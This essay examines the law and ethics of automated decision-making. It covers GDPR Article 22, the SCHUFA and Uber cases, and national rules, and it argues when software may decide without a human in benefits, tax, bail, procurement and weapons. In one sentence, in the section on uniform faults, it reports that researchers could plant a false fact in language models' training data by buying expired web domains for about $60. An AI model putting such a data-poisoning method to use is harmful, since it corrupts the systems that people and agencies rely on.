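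In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice considered how much the software influenced the result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score worked, SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA claimed it had not made a decision. The court also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits automated decisions in principle.

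This ruling makes it much harder for companies to avoid the law by having a clerk nominally approve each decision. It also places responsibility on the company that chose what counts towards the score, a responsibility that was missing when American courts relied on COMPAS. But the court didn't specify how strongly a decision must depend on the score for Article 22 to apply. The German judges who referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. A bank that refuses 980 of every 1,000 people below a cut-off would surely be covered. If it refuses 600, the score may still have decided the outcome for many of them, but it is uncertain whether Article 22 applies.

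### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions about its drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers with low customer ratings and drivers it had flagged for possible fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare. The authority found that it also permanently removed some drivers whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

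Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals. It described the suspensions for suspected fraud as usually brief and said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The fine looks enormous next to that number, which covers only one year and one reason for losing an account. It excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, who also could not earn through Uber while suspended.

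Uber also pointed out that drivers could dispute a suspension. That is not enough under Article 22, because one of the exceptions must apply and the company must then also let people contest the decision. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have looked at these decisions first.

The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* recorded in October that no court had given a final decision, and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's note from 4 November, still described the fine as under appeal. An analysis from May 2026, cited by PPC Land, found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.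 The decision therefore shows how one regulator reads Article 22, and the courts may disagree.

### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are permitted. Under the proposal, a company could rely on automation alone even where a human could have made the decision. This would matter most for the contract exception. At present, if an employee could make the same decision, that is a good reason to doubt that automation is "necessary" for the contract, and the amendment would remove that argument. AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban.

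Member states seem to have been unenthusiastic. By March 2026 a compromise draft was circulating in the Council of the EU, where their governments negotiate. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, noted that the changes to Article 22 "appear to have been removed". The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* summarises the position's main points without mentioning Article 22, which is consistent with the earlier removal but doesn't confirm it. The European Parliament must settle its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. The existing Article 22 applies until they pass a new law.

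### Four ways to permit automated decisions

Because Article 22 of the GDPR lets national law authorise automated decisions, European countries have had to decide when their authorities may make them. Germany, Finland and France set quite different limits, and Canada, where the GDPR doesn't govern public authorities, set different ones again.

| Country | Form of the rule | When software may decide alone |
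|---|---|---|
| Germany | Administrative Procedure Act, since 2017 | A legal provision allows it, and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement |
| Finland | Administrative Procedure Act, since May 2023 | People wrote the decision rules in advance, and no part of the case still needs individual judgement |
| France | Constitutional Council ruling on a data protection law, June 2018 | The authority controls the algorithm and can explain it in detail |
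| Canada | Government directive, binding on new systems since 2020 | The expected impact is low or moderate |

A ministry can satisfy the first half of Germany's rule with a regulation, so the rule is less strict than it sounds. The South African grant might have passed both halves, since regulations governed the process and the income threshold left officials no express discretion. A less famous German provision would have helped the funeral applicant. It requires an authority that uses automated procedures to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the program would miss. German tax returns, for example, have a free-text field, and if a taxpayer uses it to explain something unusual, an official has to look at the return. Under such a provision, the applicant could have written that the R3,000 was for her aunt's burial, and an official would have had to read her explanation.

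The Finnish law came after the parliamentary ombudsman's office criticised the tax administration in 2019, because its automated decisions lacked an adequate legal basis and it was unclear which official was responsible for them. Software may now complete a case after an official has assessed whatever needs judgement. People must derive the decision rules from the law, which seems to exclude a model whose rules are learned from data. Anyone who receives an unfavourable automated decision must be able to request a free review, which the authority can't automate. Such a review would have been much better than the appeals at the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which decided them on the same data as the original decisions.

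France's Constitutional Council accepted that an authority may assess someone's situation through an algorithm alone, using criteria the authority has set beforehand, but it attached conditions. The authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm treated her case. It also can't rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval. A fraud model that retrains itself every night would therefore fail. A model that officials trained, tested and then froze might pass if they could also explain it, but it's doubtful that they could explain a large neural network.

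The French conditions are stricter about secrecy than the Wisconsin court was in Loomis's case. If an authority can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone. It also has to consider any administrative appeal without relying solely on the algorithm.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires a federal department to fill in a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels, according to how serious and how reversible the effects are likely to be. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The directive also covers systems that only assist officials, so a department can't avoid the assessment by having an official sign off on the software's decision.

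The main weakness of the Canadian approach is that the department assesses itself. It can also reduce its score by 15% if it reports enough safeguards, which may be just enough to move a system down to a level where no human is needed. Reversibility is also hard to judge. If a grant is wrongly refused, the state can pay the arrears later, but that doesn't make up for the meals the applicant missed. Canada's parliament didn't vote on the levels either, since the directive comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

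### Britain, Australia and the United States

Britain has moved away from the prohibition, and since 5 February 2026 Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have generally permitted significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data. Under Article 22C, organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Companies can also rely on their own "legitimate interests" as a legal basis, whereas the EU grounds are narrower, according to Mills & Reeve. They caution that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in Britain, because the Article 22C safeguards would have applied.

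The Article 22C safeguards do not cover a decision in which a human was meaningfully involved, even if software strongly influenced it. Samiul Huq (2026) points out this gap in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (he is not the Huq who questions whether anyone has a right to a human decision). A signature alone isn't supposed to count as meaningful involvement, but a claimant who receives a signed letter can't tell whether the official studied her file or only the score. She would have to prove that the involvement was nominal before she could use the rights that might help her prove it. The Act also lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the government can change which of its own departments' decisions the safeguards cover.

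Samiul Huq looks for a remedy in the *Tameside* case of 1976, in which the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information he needs to answer the right question. The education secretary had ordered a council to reorganise its schools because he doubted it could select grammar school pupils in time, but he had not found out whether it could do so without the teachers who refused to cooperate. By the same reasoning, an official who relies heavily on a risk score should check the facts of the case and find out whether the scoring system is suitable and reliable.

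This is a good argument, and it applies however many people sign the decision. It has limited practical reach because a court intervenes only when no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is sufficient and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Samiul Huq replies that the existing test can become more demanding as officials rely more on the system. Under either approach, somebody has to take the authority to court. The duty to make adequate inquiries also doesn't apply to a company that refuses a loan.

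From 10 December 2026, Australia will require government agencies and companies covered by its Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they leave to computer programs and what personal information the programs use. The duty also covers programs that "substantially and directly" inform a human's decision. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) notes that even a spreadsheet with formulas can count. An organisation that wants to exclude a system from disclosure because people supervise it closely is advised to test regularly whether those people question the output or simply approve it.

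This duty covers more decisions than Article 22 but gives people much less protection. If it had existed in 2015, the department behind Robodebt would have had to disclose that a program used tax records to help decide who owed money. Journalists and lawyers might have noticed sooner. But a privacy policy describes kinds of decisions and kinds of data, so the department wouldn't have had to mention averaging. The rules also wouldn't have given anyone a right to a human review.

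The Australian government also plans to legislate on its own use of such systems. The Attorney-General will lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended a consistent legal framework with a clear route to review and plain-language explanations of how each process works. The framework would also give independent experts access to the rules and algorithms, which would have exposed Robodebt's income averaging at once.

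American federal agencies follow a White House memorandum, M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, whether or not a human oversees that decision. This definition avoids the difficulty with "solely". Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide suitable human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. Senior officials can waive these requirements. Under the previous memorandum, M-24-10, agencies also had to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable, but M-25-21 dropped this. Congress never voted on either memorandum, and M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 after about a year.

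### Which criteria are about legitimacy

A few criteria recur in these laws: a basis in statute, no discretion, a small or favourable effect, rules people can know, and human review afterwards. To separate concerns about legitimacy from those about capability, we can ask whether each criterion would still serve a purpose if software were as good at the task as the best official. If it would not, the criterion was about capability.

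The word "solely" has lasted longest, but it does badly on this test. In 1978 a human's participation was quite good evidence that a human had decided, because computers could do little more than keep records and do arithmetic. Participation is much weaker evidence when a program ranks the applicants, recommends an answer and drafts the reasons. SCHUFA, the Australian duty and the American memorandum all depend instead on how far software shaped the result, which is closer to the question of who holds the power.

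A statutory basis is still needed however good the software becomes, because excellent performance doesn't give anyone the right to decide. But a broad permission achieves little. Well before Robodebt, Australian social security law let the head of the department use computer programs for any decision he could make himself. The law authorised the use of a computer but didn't specify what could count as proof in those decisions.

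The bar on automating discretion is partly about capability. When Germany adopted it, software could apply a threshold but could hardly weigh one family's hardship against another's. Current language models can produce a plausible assessment, though it may be a poor one, so it is now riskier to base the bar on what computers can't do. The better reason for it is that automation transfers choices from officials to the system's designers. Parliament could fix this by approving the designers' rule, so the bar is partly a substitute for that specific authorisation. The bar also misses choices about what ordinary words such as "income" mean.

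Automating favourable decisions is easier to justify because a person who gets what she asked for has suffered no interference. Finland therefore doesn't require a way to seek review when an automated decision grants the request, and German data protection law makes it easier for insurers to automate decisions that pay a claim in full. The principle works less well when something is scarce, since a program that gives one child the last place at a school also refuses the next child.

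Canada's concern with serious effects rests on two grounds. Power over more important matters needs more justification, whoever exercises it. But requiring a human for the most serious decisions also assumes that a human will make fewer serious mistakes, an empirical claim that may be false for some tasks. If it is false, the rule needs another defence, perhaps that someone should have to answer personally for a decision such as taking a child into care.

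Knowable rules matter even if the software never errs, because citizens can't tell whether a secret system governs them rightfully. France requires control of the software and an intelligible explanation, so a type of model nobody could explain in 2018 might become acceptable if researchers learned to explain it. Finland instead requires people to write the rules beforehand. This is easier to enforce, but it ties the law to a particular way of building software and might exclude even a short, readable formula fitted to data.

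Human review afterwards is the hardest to classify. If its only purpose is to catch errors, better software could eventually do it, and might catch more than a hurried official. But the funeral applicant also needs someone who can accept that the rule overlooked her situation, has the power to pay her, and is accountable for refusing. Every country in the table gives her some way to reach a person after an adverse decision, but none of their laws specifies which of these functions requires a person.

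## When legitimacy could justify removing the human

Germany, Finland and France already let software decide some cases alone, and people who want to go further usually point to how good the software has become. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, puts the idea clearly for the courts. AI doesn't have to be perfect, he says, only better than human judges, and if it is, we may even have a duty to adopt it. Spelled out, the capability argument runs:

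1. Software decides a certain kind of case at least as well as officials do.
2. If it does, the state may let the software decide those cases without an official.
3. Therefore, the state may remove the official from those cases.

Recent experiments make it harder to deny that the software performs so well, and an argument that relies on denying it would be incomplete even if the denial were true.

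### Language models as judges

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran reworded its instructions but could not make it behave more like the judges.

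Their next study, *Silicon Formalism*, tested models on which state's law applies to a car accident, an everyday question that 61 federal judges had answered earlier. Wyoming has a simple rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's looser standard favours the state with the more significant relationship to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech account of the study, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 50%, o4-mini 79% and Gemini 3 Pro 100%. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it would be unwise to assume that current models do worse.

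The comparison may be unfair to the judges. A standard leaves them some discretion, but a judge who departed from the expected answer to avoid an unjust result counts as wrong, just like one who misread the file. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account, adds that the design can't separate the effect of a rule or standard from judges' preference for one state's law over another's. But the judges also made mistakes under Wyoming's simple rule. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the judges had occasionally made factual or legal errors. At least part of the gap is therefore due to error. Both experiments supplied the facts in writing, so they didn't test whether a model can tell which witness is lying.

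Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a strict rule that would produce a bad decision, so they don't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. This is sometimes true, but in the war crimes case the judges' departures favoured likeable defendants, and probably no legislature wanted likeable people to have a better chance on appeal. Whether such a departure is wisdom or favouritism depends partly on whether the judge was entitled to make it, which comparing scores can't establish.

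Sometimes the law gives no clear answer. Eric Alston and William Lehr, in a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), identify three kinds of such cases: those with facts the law did not anticipate, those where settled facts could fall on either side of a legal line, and those that require weighing things with no common measure. The South African funeral money case was of the second kind. Alston and Lehr argue that judgment in all three kinds can't be reduced to computation, because it draws on human values that people contest and keep renegotiating.

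Alston and Lehr's claim may be too strong, since a current language model could probably say something sensible about the funeral money. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reported that Duke University researchers tested chatbots on what a "reasonable person" would think or do. The chatbots performed well in some areas but showed worrying trends. Even if later models fix those problems, "income" would still have two defensible readings, and someone would need the right to choose between them.

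Even if software applied the law perfectly and handled the hard cases wisely, that alone would not entitle the state to remove the official. A program's better judgement gives its owner no right to set bail, just as Joe's better judgement of defendants gave him none. The official may also be there for reasons other than accuracy. Posner said that in a close case that could go either way, he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". A human's coin flip is no more accurate than a program's, so his reason has to be about who answers for the result. And software that is more accurate than judges working alone might still be less accurate than software with a judge who checks its facts.

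### An argument from legitimacy

Removing human judgement can make a decision more legitimate even if the replacement has no skill. Suppose a popular school has 100 places and 300 suitable applicants. Parents may reasonably prefer a lottery to a head teacher who could favour her friends' children, although the lottery can't judge children as well as she can.

The same thought supports a different argument for automated decisions:

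1. The case for requiring a human in a decision depends on what she does there: catching mistakes, making exceptions, answering for the result, treating the person affected as an equal, or refusing an unlawful order.
2. In some kinds of decision she does none of these things, or the good she does is smaller than the harm from her favouritism, bribe-taking, unequal treatment or delay.
3. In some of those decisions, the software has democratic authorisation, the deployer can explain how it decides, an independent body audits it, and people can appeal to someone able to change the result.
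4. Such a decision is at least as rightful without the human as with her.
5. If a decision is at least as rightful without the human, the state may remove her.
6. Therefore, in some kinds of decision, the state may remove the human.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several writers support parts of it, but none states the whole, and some would reject the conclusion. Huq supports the opening claim, since he denies that people have a general right to a human decision and asks what a human would contribute. Coglianese supports the claim that officials can make things worse. He says that software poses no risk of capture or corruption if its designers are accountable to the public and its objectives match the law and serve nobody's private interest. Stone and Mittelstadt defend the need for authorisation, Lazar for explanation, and Citron for a usable appeal. According to Legal Theory Blog's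 *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026), Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath look for the tasks within a court's work where a strong model would not offend due process. That fits an argument limited to some kinds of decision.

The step to "at least as rightful" is the least secure. Lazar and the others treat their conditions as necessary for rightful power, but none of them says the four together are sufficient. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would deny that they are sufficient for a criminal trial. The step therefore has to be defended for each kind of decision.

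Accuracy matters in this argument too, but less. A program that refused a grant to half the people who qualified would not be carrying out what parliament authorised. It has to be accurate enough to do so, but it doesn't have to be more accurate than the best caseworker.

The conclusion also applies only to the decision. Coglianese worries that an automated state could lack empathy, and wants people to keep the chance to talk to an official, express their views and have someone acknowledge their situation. An agency could remove the caseworker who approves claims and still employ people to answer the telephone. Claimants would lose more than they gained if the agency used the argument to remove both.

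### Paying benefits and assessing tax

Suppose 100,000 families qualify for a child benefit, but only 80,000 apply. The agency already has birth and income records for 97,000 of the families, so it could pay those families without waiting for a form. At least 17,000 more families would get the money, and the 3,000 missing from the records could still apply. An official who approved each payment would have almost nothing to decide and would only delay the money.

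The case for removing the human is strong, provided that the agency never treats a family's absence from its records as a refusal. It also shouldn't demand money back years later from a family that did nothing wrong, because enrolling families automatically would then put some of them in debt automatically. Families should be able to decline, since some may not want the agency to combine their records.

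Routine tax assessment is similar. Coglianese reports that linked government records let people in Estonia file their taxes without dealing with an official, and that automating many such processes saves the country an estimated 2% of GDP a year. A clerk applying the published rates by hand could add only mistakes or favours. This holds only while the taxpayer and the tax office agree on the facts. If the office wants to estimate someone's unreported income or penalise her for dishonesty, it is making a contested judgement about her, and a person should take over.

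### Arbitration by consent

Two companies that disagree over a R200,000 delivery could agree to let software settle the matter. The money is theirs, so they can give up a human hearing for a quick and cheap answer, just as they could agree to toss a coin. Posner thinks AI may spread in private arbitration before it spreads in the courts, and notes that the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform. Coglianese reports that eBay and PayPal already resolve complaints with automated tools that don't directly involve employees. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes the work of Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, on a legal decision-maker that would make mistakes, as judges do, but would have enough time for its cases.

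The argument is much weaker when a phone company's standard contract sends every dispute to software that the company selected and pays for. The customer may have no other company to turn to, and the software's vendor has the same reason to please its regular client as an auditor in Gujarat had. Courts usually enforce arbitration awards, so the state helps impose the result. It should do so only if both sides could realistically have insisted on a human and a court can set aside an award that ignored what one side submitted.

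### Albania's virtual minister

The legitimacy argument is most tempting in public procurement, because officials who award contracts are well placed to sell them. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a "virtual minister" for procurement, and promised tenders completely free of corruption. He said that technology has no friends, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins". Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), Rama also said that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, so by his own account Albania hadn't removed the human.

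Diella's work was more modest than its title. In January 2026 it helped people apply for public services online but did not yet assess bidders, though that was planned, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which cited The New York Times. The online service replaced a system in which people bribed officials to get documents or appointments quickly. An official who delays a certificate until someone pays her serves none of the purposes that could justify her presence, so replacing her is a good example of rightful removal.

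In December 2025, prosecutors placed the director and deputy director of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest, on suspicion of involvement in rigging tenders. *OCCRP*, an Albanian account of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets and that prosecutors suspect a criminal group of kidnapping a businessman who had challenged the agency's tenders. No court had convicted anyone when the account appeared. The tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's development.

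The suspects may be innocent, but the case still exposes a gap in Rama's reasoning. Software has no cousins, but the people who configure it do. Suppose two companies bid for a contract and receive these scores out of 100:

| | Price | Experience | Total if price counts for 70% | Total if price counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 60 | 81 | 72 |
| Company B | 70 | 85 | 74.5 | 79 |

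Whoever sets the scoring weights after seeing the bids can choose the winner, even if the program applies them equally to every bid. Publishing the weights before anyone bids removes most of this power, but an official can still write a specification that only one company can meet.

Software could reasonably award contracts for standard goods, such as paper or fuel, if a body outside the purchasing agency fixed the formula beforehand and logged every change to it. Contracts for a hospital or a motorway are different, because awarding them mostly involves judging the quality of the design.

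### Bail

Winter's best evidence for the capability argument concerns bail. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on data about 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, then tested it on more than 100,000 other cases. In simulations, it cut missed court dates and rearrests by 14.4% to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates and rearrests. When the researchers set the model to match the crime rate under the judges' decisions, it jailed 40.8% fewer African Americans and 44.6% fewer Hispanics.

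Winter argues that such a model also offers "transparency of options", because citizens could see the trade-offs of each choice, such as how many more people would miss court if judges detained fewer defendants. This benefits democracy, but the benefit comes from the simulation and doesn't require replacing judges. A parliament could study the figures, write a better bail law and leave judges to apply it.

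The simulations also don't establish who may lock up a particular defendant on the basis of a forecast. People lose jobs and homes while detained, and a later apology won't restore them. The argument works better for release. Software could free everyone who faces a minor charge and is rated low-risk, and send the rest to a judge, so nobody would lose their liberty without a hearing. But judges might start to treat failure to get automatic release as evidence of guilt or danger, and victims could fairly ask who is responsible for a release that went wrong. A legislature could try the proposal in one district first.

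### Criminal judgment

Winter assumes, as the capability argument does, an AI that equals or surpasses people in everything judging requires, and he still finds a serious danger. Courts without humans would have less democratic legitimacy, so legislatures would feel justified in giving them narrower instructions and less discretion. Voters who disliked a verdict would blame the legislature for a bad law or a biased system, which would push even politicians who value independent courts to tighten control. Minorities could then lose one of their main protections against the majority.

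Winter admits that this outcome is uncertain, and several steps could fail. Voters might trust an AI court more than its predecessor. A more direct threat is that somebody has to maintain the software, and an update could change how every court in the country decides, with few outsiders noticing. Governments have sometimes removed many judges at once, but the public can see that happen, and the replacements may still rule against the government. Moving control of the software to the courts would help, though someone would still have to appoint and pay the engineers.

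The case for being judged by an equal is also strongest in criminal verdicts. Both considerations count against removing the human from a finding of guilt, so doing so looks wrong even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who doubts that AI judges would need role-reversibility, would presumably not accept this as a matter of principle.

### The use of force

The legitimacy argument requires a chance to appeal, and a decision to kill someone allows none, which is enough to defeat the argument here. The people at risk are also often foreigners, who had no part in authorising the weapon. Both problems also arise when a soldier fires, but a soldier can refuse an order to shoot at a crowd, and a court can try him if he obeys it.

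Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that software might kill fewer civilians because it never panics or takes revenge. If that were true, it would be a strong reason to let software stop soldiers from firing, but it would not show that software should fire without a human. Letting software shoot down an incoming missile is easier to accept, because the target isn't a person and a human may be too slow to respond.

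The verdicts on all of these cases, with the contested ones marked, are as follows:

| Decision | Authorisation | Discretion | Severity | Reversibility | May software decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment in a benefit | A statute that says who qualifies | Very little | Low, because the family gains | High, since the agency can stop paying | Yes |
| Routine tax assessment | A statute and published rates | Little while the facts are agreed | Moderate | High, through refunds | Yes |
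| Arbitration between willing companies | Both sides' consent | Often considerable | Limited to the sum in dispute | Depends on what they agreed | Yes (contested) |
| Arbitration under a standard consumer contract | Nominal consent | Often considerable | Sometimes high | Usually low | No (contested) |
| Public procurement | A statute and published criteria | Little for paper, a lot for a hospital | High for public money | Low once work starts | Standard goods only (contested) |
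| Release on bail | A statute, if it also sets the cut-off | Moderate | High if the defendant harms someone | Partial, since a judge can revoke bail | Minor charges only (contested) |
| Detention before trial | A statute | High | High | Low | No (contested) |
| Criminal judgment | A statute | High | Very high | Low | No (contested) |
| Force against people | Only from the attacker's own citizens | High | Extreme | None | No (contested) |

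### Discretion that moves upstream

Removing caseworkers moves their discretion to designers, so a critic may say that no system ever removes the human. An essay in Lawfare calls this the "conservation of judgment". Coan and Surden (2025) warn of the "seeming neutrality" of legal analysis by language models. They compare it with the hope, at least as old as Jeremy Bentham, of removing judges' subjectivity from law. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen also reject the claim that such models make judging more objective.

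In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), for example, language models translated legal provisions into a formal code. The models split evenly over whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act would prohibit a system that sorts people by race for law enforcement, and legal commentators disagree about this too. Either version could then decide a million cases with perfect consistency, and nobody reading the results would notice that a machine rather than a legislature had chosen between them.

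This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks software takes the politics out of a decision, but it doesn't defeat the legitimacy argument, which already requires someone with authority to approve the designers' choices. The same paper suggests a way to find those choices. A program searches for cases in which two versions of the code give different answers, then turns them into stories that people can judge. If an agency did this with two versions of its grant rules, it might find that only one counts a funeral collection as income. Parliament could then settle the question before anyone went hungry. But it could settle only the differences between those two versions, so the appeal would still matter.

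### Who benefits from removing the human

An agency that proposes to remove its caseworkers is rarely neutral. Suppose SASSA could save R40 million a year in salaries this way, but would wrongly refuse 10,000 more applicants. Those applicants would lose a total of R44.4 million a year, which would appear in SASSA's accounts as a further saving.

Politicians can also gain. Albania wants to join the EU, which demands progress against corruption, and a virtual minister attracts more attention than higher pay for inspectors. *OCCRP* quotes Bojan Perkov of the digital rights group SHARE Foundation as saying that spectacular AI announcements risk serving more as propaganda than as reform. A minister might also prefer software to officials, who can refuse his requests.

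An agency's interest in automating its decisions is a good reason not to let it make that choice alone, though its proposal may still be right and may benefit taxpayers too. For each kind of decision, the agency should have to show what its officials currently contribute and why the software makes that unnecessary, and a body that gains nothing from the change should check the evidence before the legislature votes. Legislators should be suspicious if an agency wants to automate decisions about benefit claimants but keep officials for disputes with large companies. Legislators also have interests of their own, and claimants are usually a minority of voters, so the courts must still be able to stop a system that the majority finds convenient.

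### One fault for everyone

Human officials make scattered mistakes, whereas a program can make the same mistake in every case. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year. If each decision has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of errors is:

100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000

The actual number will nearly always be close to this, between about 4,865 and 5,135 in 95% of years. Now suppose that a program applies one rule to everybody, and that there is a 5% chance that the rule is wrong for all of them. The expected number of errors is:

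0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000

The averages are equal, but the program will most likely make no errors at all, and has a one in 20 chance of making 100,000. The second prospect is worse than the averages suggest. Food banks and appeal tribunals might cope with 5,000 wrongful refusals spread over a year, but they would collapse under 100,000. (The contrast is less sharp in practice, because caseworkers who share a faulty manual also make the same mistakes.)

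*The Algorithmic Leviathan*, by Creel and Hellman, raises a further problem. It argues that an arbitrary decision is usually not a serious moral wrong by itself, but becomes one when the same algorithm, or several algorithms built from the same data, shuts the same person out of many opportunities. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants independently, all three will refuse only about 13 good applicants in 100,000. If the lenders use the same model, all three will refuse the same 5,000, even though the total number of wrong refusals is unchanged.

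Deliberate sabotage of a model can also affect the agencies that share it, and agencies that use different vendors may still depend on the same underlying model. At a panel reported by Harvard Law School, a speaker described a paper in which Google researchers found that someone could plant a false fact in large language models' training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains.

On the other hand, a uniform fault can be much easier to find and undo. Suppose the agency decides 2,000 cases a week, and a reviewer checks 20 of them at random. If the rule is wrong for everybody and she can recognise the fault, she will find it in the first week. The agency can then stop the program, search its records and correct all 2,000 cases. In the human system, her weekly sample would find about one mistake and leave about 99 uncorrected. The expected number of people affected by the uniform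 fault would be 5% of 2,000, or 100, compared with 5,000 under scattered human error.

This advantage disappears if nobody recognises the fault or acts on it. Tribunals repeatedly identified the error in Robodebt's uniform averaging, but the department carried on for years. Narrower faults are also harder to spot. If a rule goes wrong in one case in 100, a weekly sample of 20 has only about an 18% chance of including an example. An agency should therefore introduce a program gradually, check more cases at first, and have a legal duty to reopen every similar case when it finds a fault. Where the agency can't undo the harm, as with detention or a killing, quick detection comes too late for the people already affected.

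### Getting the human back

Kentucky's social workers lost skills while a program did part of their work. Similarly, a legislature that wants to end an automated system may find that nobody remembers how to decide a case without it. The legislature would still have the legal power to end the system but could hardly use it in practice.

An agency can guard against this by having officials decide a random sample of cases from scratch. If each case takes half an hour, deciding 5% of 100,000 cases a year would take 2,500 hours, or fewer than two full-time staff. Comparing their decisions with the program's would also help reveal faults. But deciding all 100,000 cases by hand would need about 31 staff, so two people could train replacements but could not take over immediately.

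Some losses would take much longer to repair. Winter discusses an argument by the legal scholar Michaels that human courts keep judges, lawyers and law professors paying attention to the law. If nobody could influence a judgment by arguing well, few people would have reason to learn how, and the public might respond weakly when a government abused its power. Winter replies that lawyers and scholars might usefully turn their attention to how legislatures make the law. He may be right, but if he is wrong, the country would have to rebuild its legal profession. A tax office could probably retrain its clerks within a year or two, which is one more reason to begin with tax assessment and to keep criminal judgment out of any experiment.
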